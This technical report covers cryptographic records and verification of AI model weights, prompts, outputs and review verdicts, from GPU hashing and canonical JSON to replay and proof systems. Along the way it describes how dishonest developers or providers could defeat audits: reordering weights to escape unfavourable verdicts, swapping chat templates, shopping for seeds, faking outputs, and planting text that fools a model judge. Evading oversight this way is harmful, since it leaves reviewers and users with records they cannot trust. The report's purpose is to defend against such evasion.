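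CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model: that it has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it, and that it has a certain property, such as a test score. An alignment verdict could be signed as a property claim. The signature shows who made the claim, and readers decide whether to trust that person. Readers can hold a reviewer accountable for a false verdict, and doubt that reviewer's later claims, only if someone discovers that the verdict was false.

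Most of the adoption companies have announced concerns the first kind of claim. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signed models automatically on upload. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions cover Granite models signed under an identity the company labels a preview. Red Hat's *Technology previews* lists model signing among features that are not yet a standard part of its product.

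These efforts cover a small part of the field. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest open hub, hosts more than two million models, and that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared signing practices on Hugging Face and three software registries and found that requiring signatures increased their number, while dedicated tools improved their quality. If that holds for models, better tools alone will not get most of them signed.

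### Hashing weights in GPU memory

Checking a large model before every use takes time. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), but standard signing tools hash files on a computer's main processor. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds this way. Some systems load weights from storage straight into GPU memory, and hashing on the main processor would force them onto a slower route. The paper's prototype, also called Sentry, loads the model first and hashes it on the GPU.

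Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of GPU threads hash one block each. It can then combine the block digests in two ways. One is a Merkle tree. The other is a lattice hash, which adds the block digests up:

L = h(1 ‖ M1) + h(2 ‖ M2) + … + h(k ‖ Mk).

Here M1 to Mk are the blocks and h is an ordinary hash function. Sentry treats each 64-byte digest as a row of 32 numbers and adds the rows position by position, keeping only the last 16 bits of each sum. Addition gives the same result in any order, so Sentry includes each block's index when computing its digest. Otherwise someone could rearrange the blocks without changing L.

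The sum is easy to update. If fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) changes block 7, the software subtracts that block's old digest and adds the new one. With a Merkle tree, it must recompute every digest on the path from the block to the root. The lattice version can also add small layers to the total while the GPU is still working on large ones, which made hashing layer by layer 5% to 41% faster in Gan and Ghodsi's tests.

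Adding digests also helps an attacker, who can prepare many variants of every block and search for a combination whose digests add up to the original sum. This is called the generalised birthday attack. For a sum of about a million 512-bit digests, roughly the number in GPT2-XL, the standard estimate is around 2^44 steps, compared with 2^128 for a collision in SHA-256. A developer under review might well attempt 2^44 steps. Lattice hashes need much longer digests to resist the attack, so the Merkle version is the safer choice for verdicts.

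Sentry can produce one digest for the whole model and, optionally, one for each layer. With the layer digests, a reviewer can see which layers fine-tuning has changed and confirm that the others are the same. Hashing layer by layer is slower when a model has many layers. ResNet152, an image model with 60 million weights in 932 layers, took longer to hash this way than VGG19, which has 143 million weights in 38 layers.

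The fastest scheme reads the layers directly from where they are stored in memory. On the GPU used for most of the tests, this scheme with Merkle trees was 11 to 269 times faster than the main processor, with the highest figure for GPT2-XL and the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 30 times, depending on the model and memory scheme. For GPT2-XL, reading the layers in place needed 54 megabytes of extra memory, while copying them into one continuous block first needed 8,623 megabytes, as much as the model itself. Signing took about 9 milliseconds with a single digest and up to 38 milliseconds with a digest for every layer.

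Four types of GPU produced identical digests, which matters if a reviewer and a provider use different hardware. But Sentry supports only NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model tested was GPT2-XL, which is tiny compared with current models that occupy many GPUs. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that whoever runs the check is honest. A dishonest provider could run Sentry on the approved weights and serve different ones.

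### Checking weights as they load

A signature check verifies the weights only at the time it runs. If someone alters the disk after the check but before the software reads the weights, the model that runs is not the one that passed. Tinfoil worries about this because its models run on machines whose controlling software might be malicious. Its tool, Modelwrap, checks every block as it is read.

Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model, arranges the files in a standard layout and packs them into a read-only disk image. It then builds a Merkle tree over the image and publishes the root. When the server starts, the root is one of the operating system's start-up settings, which the hardware includes in its signed report. Linux's dm-verity then checks every read from the image against that root, much as fs-verity does for a single file. The inference software needs no changes.

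In Tinfoil's own measurements, packing took 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model and a little over 13 minutes for a 554-gigabyte one. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks. This delay occurs only at start-up, because the weights then stay in GPU memory. dm-verity does not check that memory, so it cannot detect changes to the weights there.

The root of a disk image also differs from the root of a manifest, even if both cover the same files. If a reviewer signs a verdict on a manifest and Tinfoil serves the image, someone has to rebuild the image from the files in the manifest, confirm its root and sign a statement that both roots cover the same files. Anyone can do this for a public model. Users of a private model can check that the image's root stays the same from day to day, but only someone with access to the weights can link it to the manifest.

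### Same bytes and same behaviour

Two models have the same bytes if their files match exactly, and the same function if they give the same probabilities for every possible input. Users care about the function, but nobody can check it by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A digest is a practical substitute, but it can separate models that behave alike or match models that behave differently.

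| Case | Digests of the weight files | Behaviour | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same numbers in another file format | Differ | Same | Too strict |
| Hidden units in another order | Differ | Same, apart from rounding | Too strict |
| Quantised copy | Differ | Nearly the same on most inputs | Strict, with good reason |
| Same weights, another chat template | Match | Possibly very different | Too loose |

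The first case is common, because publishers often release one model in several formats. Hashing the numbers instead of the file would give every format the same digest. The canonical form would contain each weight table's name, its shape, and its values in one agreed number format. It needs the shape because the same six numbers can fill a table of two rows or three. But Google warns that some file formats let attackers hide code that runs when someone loads the model. Only a digest of the file would cover that code, so a record can include both digests.

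Reordering hidden units changes the numbers themselves. Hidden units are the intermediate values inside a layer, and their order is arbitrary. Take a simple network with input x, output y and a function σ that acts on each hidden unit separately:

y = W2 σ(W1 x).

Let P be a matrix that puts the units in a different order, and Pᵀ the matrix that restores the old order. Replace W1 with PW1 and W2 with W2Pᵀ. Because σ treats every unit alike, σ(PW1 x) = Pσ(W1 x), and the new output is

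W2 Pᵀ P σ(W1 x) = W2 σ(W1 x) = y.

A layer with 4,096 hidden units has more than 10^13,000 such orderings. They all compute the same function, apart from small rounding differences, but practically all have different digests. Sorting the units by some rule before hashing would remove these duplicates but not others. For example, if σ is the common function that turns negative numbers into zero, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it also leaves the function unchanged.

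This strictness does little harm to favourable verdicts but makes unfavourable ones easy to escape. If an honest provider reorders the units, users see a mismatch, and the provider can explain it or go back to the reviewed file. But a developer whose model failed a review can reorder its units, or flip one unimportant bit, and publish the same model under a new digest that has no bad verdict attached.

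Catching this requires a looser test of identity. The Cisco toolkit that Help Net Security describes tests whether two models share an origin. It first compares their architecture and, if that leaves doubt, compares patterns in the weights, such as the geometry of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token). Reordering the hidden units inside a layer doesn't change the embeddings, so this comparison should still find the match. But Cisco chose patterns that survive fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can make a safe model unsafe. A shared origin is therefore a good reason to check whether an old unfavourable verdict still applies, but not to assume that a favourable one does.

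Quantising a model does change its behaviour, if only slightly. Rounding weights to the nearest tenth turns 0.34 into 0.3 and 0.37 into 0.4. Most outputs may stay the same, but if two tokens have scores of 5.02 and 5.01, a small error can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. If the original and the copy behaved alike on 500 random prompts, they could still differ on as many as 0.6% of prompts, by the same calculation as for 500 clean acts, and those prompts might include the dangerous ones. A developer who knows how a provider will round the weights could also try to train a model that misbehaves only after rounding.

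The mismatch therefore correctly shows users that the reviewer tested different weights, but it does not necessarily invalidate the verdict on the original. CoSAI asks producers to sign every derived model, including quantised ones. If the rounding method is deterministic, the producer can also publish the method and both digests. Anyone with the original weights can then repeat the conversion and confirm that the copy came from them.

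The fourth case is the most dangerous, because users see a match and have no reason to look further. Suppose a reviewer tested a model with a template that adds a default instruction to refuse dangerous requests. If a provider removes that instruction, the weight digest still matches the verdict. A manifest that includes the template would reveal an edit to the template file, but the provider could leave the file alone and tell the inference code to use another template. To rule that out, the record also needs a digest of the text that reached the model.

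## Recording the prompt, the output and the verdict

The text that reaches a model usually contains far more than the user typed. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot at five past two, "Can I take two more now?" Nobody can judge an answer from that question alone. Earlier in the conversation, the customer mentioned taking two 500-milligram paracetamol tablets at noon. The system prompt tells the model to follow the product leaflet, and the software has added a passage from the leaflet that requires at least four hours between doses. The model answers that the customer should wait until four o'clock. If the customer had taken the tablets at eight in the morning, the same answer would have been needlessly strict.

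### One exchange, field by field

An act record for this exchange might look like this, with F1 to F12 standing for digests:

```
{
  "adapters": [],
  "documents": ["F1"],
  "hash": "sha-256",
  "history": ["F2", "F3"],
  "inference_code": "F4",
  "input_text": "F5",
  "input_tokens": "F6",
  "model_manifest": "F7",
  "output_text": "F8",
  "output_tokens": "F9",
  "precision": "16-bit weights, 32-bit sums",
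  "sampling": {"max_tokens": 400, "seed": "41",
               "temperature": 0.7, "top_p": 0.95},
  "system_prompt": "F10",
  "time": "2026-03-02T14:05:00Z",
  "tools": "F11",
  "user_message": "F12"
}
```

The manifest, adapters, inference code and precision identify the model and its software. The other fields record the input, how the software sampled the answer, and the output.

The history holds the customer's earlier message and the model's reply to it. Chat software typically resends the whole history with each new message, so it can alter a past reply or insert one that the model never wrote. If the history shows the model already agreeing to something, the model may be more willing to continue. To expose altered or inserted replies, the record can list each earlier reply with the digest of the act that produced it. A reply without such an act may have come from somewhere else.

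The record needs to include the document passages exactly as the model received them. A title or web address isn't enough, because the manufacturer may revise the leaflet. The tools field covers the descriptions of any functions the model may call, such as a check for drug interactions. These descriptions are part of the input and can affect the answer even if the model doesn't call any of the functions.

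The input text is everything above, joined together by the chat template. It can include text that appears in no other field, such as the current time. In the example, the model can infer that only two hours have passed if the software put the time in its input. The record's own time field shows when the run took place, but that time may not have been in the model's input.

Recording a digest of each part of the input, as well as of the whole, lets a reviewer see which part differs between two acts. It also lets the pharmacy disclose the leaflet passage without disclosing the conversation.

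The recorded output should include any reasoning the model wrote before its answer, even if the service hides this from the customer. If a filter rewrites the answer before the customer sees it, the record needs another digest for the delivered text, since a reviewer might approve one version and object to the other.

### Canonical form

Hashing the whole record gives one digest for the act. But two programs can write the same record differently:

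```
{"temperature": 0.70, "seed": "41"}
{"seed":"41","temperature":0.7}
```

Most software treats these lines as equal, but their bytes differ, so their digests do too. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) defines a canonical form for JSON, the text format used here. Its rules sort the field names at every level, remove spaces between elements, write each number in one fixed way and encode the result as UTF-8. Both lines then become the second one. The rules keep list items in their original order, which suits a conversation. The document, also known as RFC 8785, is informational and not an official internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it.

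The scheme treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which cannot represent all large integers. The seeds 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would both be encoded as 9007199254740992, so two different acts could have the same digest even if the hash function has no weakness. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text, which is why the seed above is in quotation marks.

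The scheme also leaves characters as they are. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two forms look identical on screen but have different digests. Keeping them distinct is right for an act record, because a tokeniser may also treat them differently.

People who exchange records need to agree on the fields and how to fill them in, as well as on a canonical form. If one program writes an empty list of adapters and another omits the field, or if they write the time in different time zones, the digests will differ even in the same canonical form.

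Existing tools don't always sort the fields before hashing. In a copy of lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that runs language models on benchmarks, uploaded to Hugging Face by the user BayesTensor, the code hashes each test item as JSON without sorting the field names. The digests match as long as everyone loads the same dataset in the same way, but if someone rearranges the dataset's columns, every item can get a new digest.

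### Text or tokens

The text that reviewers read can correspond to several different sequences of the tokens that the model processes. If the model generates "dosage" as two tokens, "dos" and "age", a tokeniser that has a single token for the word will convert the text back into a different sequence. Similarly, if a customer types the characters of a chat template's marker, some software converts them into the marker's own token, which the model may interpret as the start of a new turn. Other software treats them as ordinary characters.

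It is best to hash both the text, for reviewers, and the tokens, for anyone who reruns the model. If only one can be hashed, the tokens are the better choice, because the tokeniser in the manifest can turn them back into text. Tokens also need a canonical form, such as four bytes for each token's number.

### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results. Suppose the pharmacy's agent looks up the customer's prescriptions, opens a web page about drug interactions, calculates the remaining daily dose and then answers. Each step gets its own record, with the model's input and output, the tool call and the tool's result. Let e_i be the digest of the record for step i, and let e_0 cover the starting conditions. The software then links the steps into a chain:

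s_0 = H(e_0), s_i = H(s_(i−1) ‖ e_i).

The last value, s_4, identifies the whole run. If someone removes the second step, the third link becomes H(s_1 ‖ e_3) instead of H(s_2 ‖ e_3), and every later link changes with it. Swapping two steps has the same effect.

The operator can still delete a step and recompute the chain from there. The chain protects the record only once some of its values are stored where the operator can't change them, such as in a transparency log. Logging each link as it forms protects the record better than logging only s_4, because the operator then can't wait to see how the run ends before deciding what to record. The final record should also state that the run ended and how many steps it took. Otherwise the operator could cut off the last steps and present the rest as a complete run.

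To check step 5,000 of a 10,000-step run against the last link, a reviewer needs the link from step 4,999 and the digests of all 5,000 later steps, about 160 kilobytes. If the operator puts the steps in a Merkle tree instead, 14 digests are enough. Some agents run several tools at once or hand parts of a task to other agents. A step that combines their results should include the latest digest from each branch.

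Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), already collects much of what such a chain would cover. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes how to extract tables from Inspect's logs with one row per message or event, including each event's type, timing and content. Settings can change during a run, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists a record for such changes, with the new value, who made the change and when. An agent record should likewise give the settings for each step.

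A hash chain cannot preserve the web pages, files and servers an agent uses. The web page about interactions may change the next day, and the recorded digest would no longer match it. The operator therefore needs to keep a copy, which anyone can check against the digest. Even a matching copy does not show that the website served that page, because the operator could have invented it before hashing it. Similarly, if the agent deletes or edits a file, a second run starts from a different state. A tester who controls the machine can save and hash its whole disk before the run, but cannot do this for other people's servers.

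### Private and guessable content

Publishing plain digests of a medical conversation could expose it, because outsiders can guess short messages such as "yes" and check each guess against the digests. Long texts can also be vulnerable. If an outsider has a copy of the whole input with only the time of the first dose blacked out, they can recover the time with at most 1,440 guesses, one for each minute of the day.

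The remedy is to replace the digest of every field that contains private text with a commitment. Each field needs its own random value r, so that the pharmacy can open the leaflet passage and the answer without opening the rest. If the history has a random value but the input text does not, an outsider can test guesses about the history against the input text's digest.

Fresh random values also hide whether two acts share the same content. For a secret system prompt, the provider can reuse the same random value until the prompt changes, so users can at least see that it hasn't changed. The manifest digest of a public model should have no random value, because people need to compare it with the published one.

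If the customer later asks the pharmacy to delete the conversation, the pharmacy can destroy the text and the random values. Outsiders can then no longer test guesses against the commitments that remain in the log, but nobody can check the verdict against the conversation either.

### The verdict

A verdict on the paracetamol exchange could be another short JSON record, which the reviewer puts into canonical form and signs:

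```
{
  "act": "A1",
  "date": "2026-03-09",
  "finding": "acceptable",
  "opened": ["documents", "input_text", "output_text"],
  "reasons": "A2",
  "reviewer": "reviewer@audit.example",
  "standard": "A3"
}
```

A1 is the digest of the act record. For a verdict on 500 acts, A1 could be the root of a Merkle tree over their records, with the findings listed in the same order.

A3 is the digest of the standard that the reviewer applied. The standard might be a page of rules, for example that the answer must respect the leaflet's limits and must not assume facts the customer hasn't given. If the standard's author later relaxes the rules, the verdict still refers to the old version. The standard should also define the possible findings, because one reviewer could take "acceptable" to mean harmless and another could take it to mean helpful.

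The "opened" field lists what the reviewer could read. A provider might keep its system prompt secret, and a reviewer who saw only the customer's message and the answer should not appear to have judged the full act.

The reviewer's signature covers the finding, while the provider remains responsible for the truth of the act record. Content Credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, provide a precedent for separate signatures. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* extends that system by letting a named person or organisation sign a list of specific statements within a credential. A reviewer could similarly sign one finding without vouching for the rest of the file.

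When reviewers disagree, each can sign a separate verdict on the same act digest without overwriting the other's. If their verdicts cite different standards, they may agree about what happened and differ only about the rules. For example, one standard might allow a chatbot to give dosing times, while another requires it to refer every such question to a pharmacist. If the standards match, readers can compare the reviewers' reasons. Users then need their own rule for combining verdicts, such as accepting an act only if two of three reviewers approve it. Publishing only the majority's finding would hide the dissent from users who want a stricter rule.

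Because a transparency log keeps every entry, a reviewer who discovers a mistake withdraws the verdict by signing a new statement that gives the old verdict's digest, a reason and a date. The old signature still verifies, so users have to search the log for later statements before they rely on a verdict. They should also check who signed the withdrawal, since otherwise a developer could cancel an unfavourable verdict by signing a withdrawal itself.

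When someone edits a score in Inspect, the log keeps the earlier values. A user can also mark individual samples as invalid with an author, a time and a reason, but the function that removes the mark takes no author or reason. Whoever holds the log file can rewrite it, so the history protects against fraud only if someone else holds a digest of the file.

### When the judge is a model

People cannot read millions of acts, so evaluators often have another model grade them. Scorers in UK AISI's Inspect, for example, can use a model to grade outputs instead of comparing texts. The grade is then the output of a second act, and it depends on the judge's weights, prompt and settings as the chatbot's answer depends on its own. A verdict from a model judge should therefore identify both acts by their digests. If someone later finds that the judge favours long answers, or that text in an answer can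 cause it to give an undeserved high grade, evaluators can use the digests to find the verdicts that came from that judge.

If a judge returns a score such as 3.2 on an open scale, the standard also has to define which scores are acceptable. The person or organisation that signs the verdict remains responsible for choosing the judge and the threshold.

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, present a prototype that ties a judge's scores to committed weights. It covers reward models, which score a response to a prompt and are common in the training of language models. An ordinary scoring service returns only a number, so a dishonest provider could use a cheaper model or send back an old result. In VRMaaS, each score comes with an identifier for the request:

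request ID = H(service, requester, prompt digest, response digest, nonce, policy).

The nonce is a fresh random value for each request, and it has to stay secret for the same reason as the random value in a commitment. The score also comes with a commitment to the weights, identifiers for the numerical configuration and the checking software, and a proof of the calculation.

To build the proof, the provider records every matrix multiplication, addition and table lookup in order. Proving each multiplication separately would be slow, so the system checks a randomly weighted sum of the errors in many multiplications. If even one multiplication is wrong, the sum is almost certain to differ from zero. A further step proves that these calculations used the committed model weights.

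Liao and colleagues tested a more ordinary proof on two small models to see whether it would have been enough. It detected changes to the score and to the proof itself, but it remained valid when they replaced the request ID, the configuration, the model commitment, the checking software's identifier or the order of operations, or when they replayed an old result, because its statement covered none of these. A reduced version of VRMaaS rejected all eight attacks. The full system rejected 13 kinds of attack on reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights.

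Making a proof takes much longer than checking one. For the 8-billion-weight model and 512 tokens of text, producing one score and its proof took 206 seconds on a server with one high-end GPU. At that speed, scoring 500 acts one after another would take about 29 hours. Auditors needed 2 to 5 seconds to check a proof.

The proof also requires the model to run in simplified arithmetic, which changes its scores. Liao and colleagues compared the ordinary and simplified versions on 200 pairs of answers in each of 12 settings. Both versions scored the same answer higher in 93.5% to 99% of pairs, depending on the setting. Verdicts that depend on a threshold could be affected more, because they use the score itself. For the largest model and 1,024 tokens, the scores differed by 2.3 points on average, and this configuration needs finer arithmetic by the prototype's own criteria. An evaluator who has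 tested the ordinary version of a judge should therefore also test the simplified version.

The prototype's proof begins after the software has turned the text into tokens and then into the numbers that enter the first layer, so it does not prove that those numbers came from the text in the request. A dishonest provider could score a harmless answer and attach the digest of a harmful one, and the proof would still pass. Preventing this would require a proof of the conversion as well, or an auditor who has the text and repeats the conversion.

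Liao and colleagues do not claim that VRMaaS shows a reward model to be fair or well aligned. They suggest that the same record format could serve other model judges, though the proof would have to fit each model. When a provider replaces the judge, the new version gets new identifiers, and old scores can still be checked against the old ones. Users can then stop accepting scores from a version they no longer trust.

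### What existing tools record

Evaluation tools already save many of these fields but hash only some of them. By default, lm-evaluation-harness writes out all test items and model outputs, according to its *Entry points* documentation. In BayesTensor's copy of the program, each sample has separate digests of the test item, the prompt and the expected answer. The model's answer has no digest, so someone could edit it in the file and the other three digests would still match. For each run, the program also saves the model's name and loading options, the random seeds, the generation settings and the version of its own code.

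Lighteval, a similar tool from Hugging Face, also hashes samples. The *Lighteval documentation* describes a list of hashes for each task and a combined hash of that list. A code change, *MMLU Redux and Fixing the caching (#883)*, added a hash of each task's configuration after problems with saved answers. Changing a task's settings changes this hash, so the tool doesn't reuse answers from the old version for the new one. These hashes help researchers catch accidental mix-ups, but protection against a dishonest tester would also require signatures or a public log.

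Inspect saves the task, the model, the generation settings and each sample's input, output and target, as UK AISI's *Eval Logs* describes. A current example in Inspect's documentation identifies the tested model only by the name "openai/gpt-6-luna". This reflects limited access more than a limitation of the tool, because an outside evaluator who reaches a model over the internet cannot hash its weights and has to rely on a digest from the provider.

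Content Credentials come closer to a complete act record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, develops the standard mainly for images, video and audio. A credential lists a file's "ingredients", the other files and inputs that went into it. Under C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a model can be listed as an ingredient of its output, with a digest for each of the model's files. An adapter can be listed as a fine-tuned model with the base model among its ingredients. The guidance does not yet explain how to represent several models that work together, such as a chatbot and its safety filter.

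C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how to record the prompt, any reference images and the settings as separate ingredients, each with its own digest. In one example, the settings include a seed, the number of steps and how strongly the prompt guides the image. The paper warns that prompts may contain personal data and advises developers to get the prompt author's consent before including them.

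A credential can also identify the model more loosely. The 2026 paper describes a separate AI disclosure that must give the type of model but can omit its name and an identifier, such as a web address. Google's *ai_disclosure_assertion.proto* (2026), a software definition of this disclosure, has no dedicated field for a digest of the weights. A company can therefore fill in the disclosure correctly and later change the model behind the same name and address. For a verdict on an act, the credential should list the model as an ingredient with digests.

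Even the fuller version, like any record of an act, is only a claim by whoever signed it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, attributes to the signer the statements a program writes into a credential.

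## Showing that the recorded model produced the recorded output

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot told the customer to take two more tablets now, and the pharmacy wants a better answer on file. An employee types "Please wait until four o'clock", hashes the sentence, enters the digest beside those of the approved model and the real conversation, and signs the record. Every digest matches its content, although the model never produced the sentence. A critic could attribute an invented answer to a developer's model in the same way.

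Honest providers can also file false records. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A record based on the intended settings would have described a calculation the service was not performing.

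Four methods can show that the recorded model produced the recorded output: rerunning the model and requiring an exact match, rerunning it and accepting small differences, obtaining a report from secured hardware, and using a mathematical proof.

| Method | What a reader has to trust | What the checker sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Whoever reruns the model | Weights, input and output | One more run, plus a log of the conditions of the original run |
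| Approximate rerun | Whoever reruns the model, and the choice of tolerance | Weights, input and output | One quick pass over the finished text |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | No weights | A few per cent of the running time |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | No weights, if the proof is zero-knowledge | Tens of times the run itself |

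### Why identical calls can give different answers

A second run at temperature zero often fails to repeat the first word for word, even though the software always takes the highest-scoring token. This happens because rounding makes sums depend on the order of addition. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, 2,048 + 1 + 1 can come to either 2,048 or 2,050.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the unpredictable order in which GPU threads finish, which engineers often blame, is mostly not why the order of calculations changes between two identical calls to a language model. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

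Answers to the same prompt can vary because of the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up whole sums. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts, which changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

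To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Anyone who reran one of these calls would have had at most about an 8% chance of reproducing the recorded text, even though the record was accurate. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

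Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU) that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the new kernels, about 60% longer, though the lab had not tried hard to make them fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, built on this work, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims only minimal slowdown from similar kernels for its V4 model. The 60% figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of the slowdown today.

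### Replaying a run exactly

A provider can instead keep its usual software and log the conditions of each run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this on two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying them. Both were deterministic, giving the same bits every time under the same conditions, even on separate cards of the same GPU model at two cloud companies. They were not invariant, because the bits could change with conditions such as batch size.

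Kernels that use atomic additions, in which several threads add to one total in whatever order they arrive, were the exception. Qwen3-8B in one quantised format gave different results from run to run with such a kernel and stable results with another kernel. Cankaya found atomic additions only in certain kernels for models with integer weights.

Apart from those cases, someone can reproduce a run bit for bit if the provider has logged:

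1. the GPU model;
2. the exact weights, in the quantised format that the service uses;
3. how the software divides the model among GPUs, both while it reads the prompt and while it writes the answer;
4. the versions of all software, including any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each step.

This list covers only the numerical computation, so the log also needs the sampling settings and the seed. The pharmacy's act record already identifies the weights, the software and the sampling. It would need three new fields, for the GPU model, the division among GPUs and the batch sizes. The batch sizes for a 400-token answer are about 400 small whole numbers.

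In these tests, the number of other requests in the batch affected the output, but their content did not. With some software, the content matters too. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested models that turn text into vectors and found that in one 8-bit mode, the values changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. The paper calls this expected, since that mode sets its rounding from the whole batch. To replay such a run, an auditor would also need the other customers' messages.

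The auditor does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models on an ordinary processor. Some of the GPUs' shortcuts follow no published standard, so the program looks up their results in tables of the hardware's actual outputs, one of which is four gigabytes. All 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's exactly for one attention block of Qwen3-4B and a text of 4,000 tokens. The program covers only NVIDIA hardware and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most of today's leading models are of this type.

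The rounding depends so closely on the set-up that it also helps to identify it. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so a provider that reported the wrong version would fail the replay. The provider can log a digest of a single late result, such as the last layer's values at the last token, for the auditor to recompute.

Imitating a GPU in software is slow, so Cankaya proposes checking a random sample of records. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Cankaya estimates that about three large server processors could do the raw arithmetic for 3,200 conversations a day, and that imitating the GPU would require at least ten times as many. Such sampling deters large-scale fraud but provides little assurance about any one record. If the provider holds a million records,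 3,200 checks have a 0.3% chance of including the one that a reviewer has judged. A reviewer judging a single act should therefore have that act replayed.

Even if the replay matches perfectly, the provider can still cheat by choosing the seed. Suppose a model answers a question badly nine times in ten. The provider can try different seeds, find a good answer after about ten attempts and record only that one. The replay will then reproduce it. The pharmacy's record gave the seed as 41, but a reader cannot tell whether the pharmacy tried other seeds first. To prevent this, the software can derive the seed from a random value that the customer sends with the question. If the software also returns the record's digest with the answer, the customer can later show which record belongs to the conversation.

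Replaying an act requires the weights, so anyone can do it for an open model. For a closed model, the provider has to give an auditor access, and everyone else has to trust the auditor's result.

### Accepting small differences

Providers use many kinds of hardware and often lack a complete log, so several schemes accept a rerun that approximately matches the record. *TOPLOC* (2025) compares activations, the values a model computes on the way to its answer. The provider stores the 128 largest activations of the last layer and their positions in a compact form. The auditor runs the model on the prompt and finished answer together and checks whether the same activations match the stored ones within a tolerance. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

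*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of the scheme, in training a language model with help from untrusted contributors' computers. These computers generated text and attached TOPLOC data, which the organisers' validators could check up to 100 times faster than the text was generated. Contributors were rewarded for valid work and penalised for invalid work. They did not know which pieces a validator would check, so checking a random sample was enough to deter cheating.

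*TOPLOC* reports that it detected every unauthorised change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models fails to detect smaller deviations such as quantisation.

They also point out that matching activations show only that the model computes these values when it processes the text, not that it generated the text. No threshold can fix this, because the pharmacy's employee could run the invented sentence through the approved model, store the resulting activations and pass with a perfect score. Checking a record of a model's output should prevent exactly this fraud, so the record also needs a separate test of how the software chose each token.

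Karvonen and colleagues propose such a test, Token-DiFR. It relies on a common way of sampling, in which the software adds a random number g, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's score ℓ and takes the token with the highest total. The seed fixes all the random numbers. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore recompute the totals and measure how far the recorded token falls short:

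d = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c).

Here v is the token with the highest total in the auditor's run and c is the token in the record. If they are the same, d is zero. Suppose v is "four", with a total of 7.31. If c is "4", with a total of 7.29, then d is 0.02, which could easily come from rounding. If c is "six", with a total of 3.10, then d is 4.21, which is too large to come from rounding. The auditor caps very large values of d, averages d over many tokens and compares the result with averages from providers known to be honest.

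In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method separated 4-bit copies of a model from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a random sample from a 4-bit copy scores worse than a random sample from the original, so 0.5 is chance. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens for the same result, but like *TOPLOC* it cannot show who wrote the text.

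The tolerance has to be wide enough to accept every honest set-up, so small deviations can go undetected. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of GPU as honest set-ups for one Qwen model, the ordinary differences between them made it hard to detect that a provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

An average can also miss a single change. If someone changes one token in a 300-token answer, the other 299 still match, even if the change reverses the answer's meaning. Karvonen and colleagues designed the method to find faults that affect all of a provider's output, and they mention variants that give more weight to rare large gaps. An auditor checking one act should look at the largest gap as well as the average.

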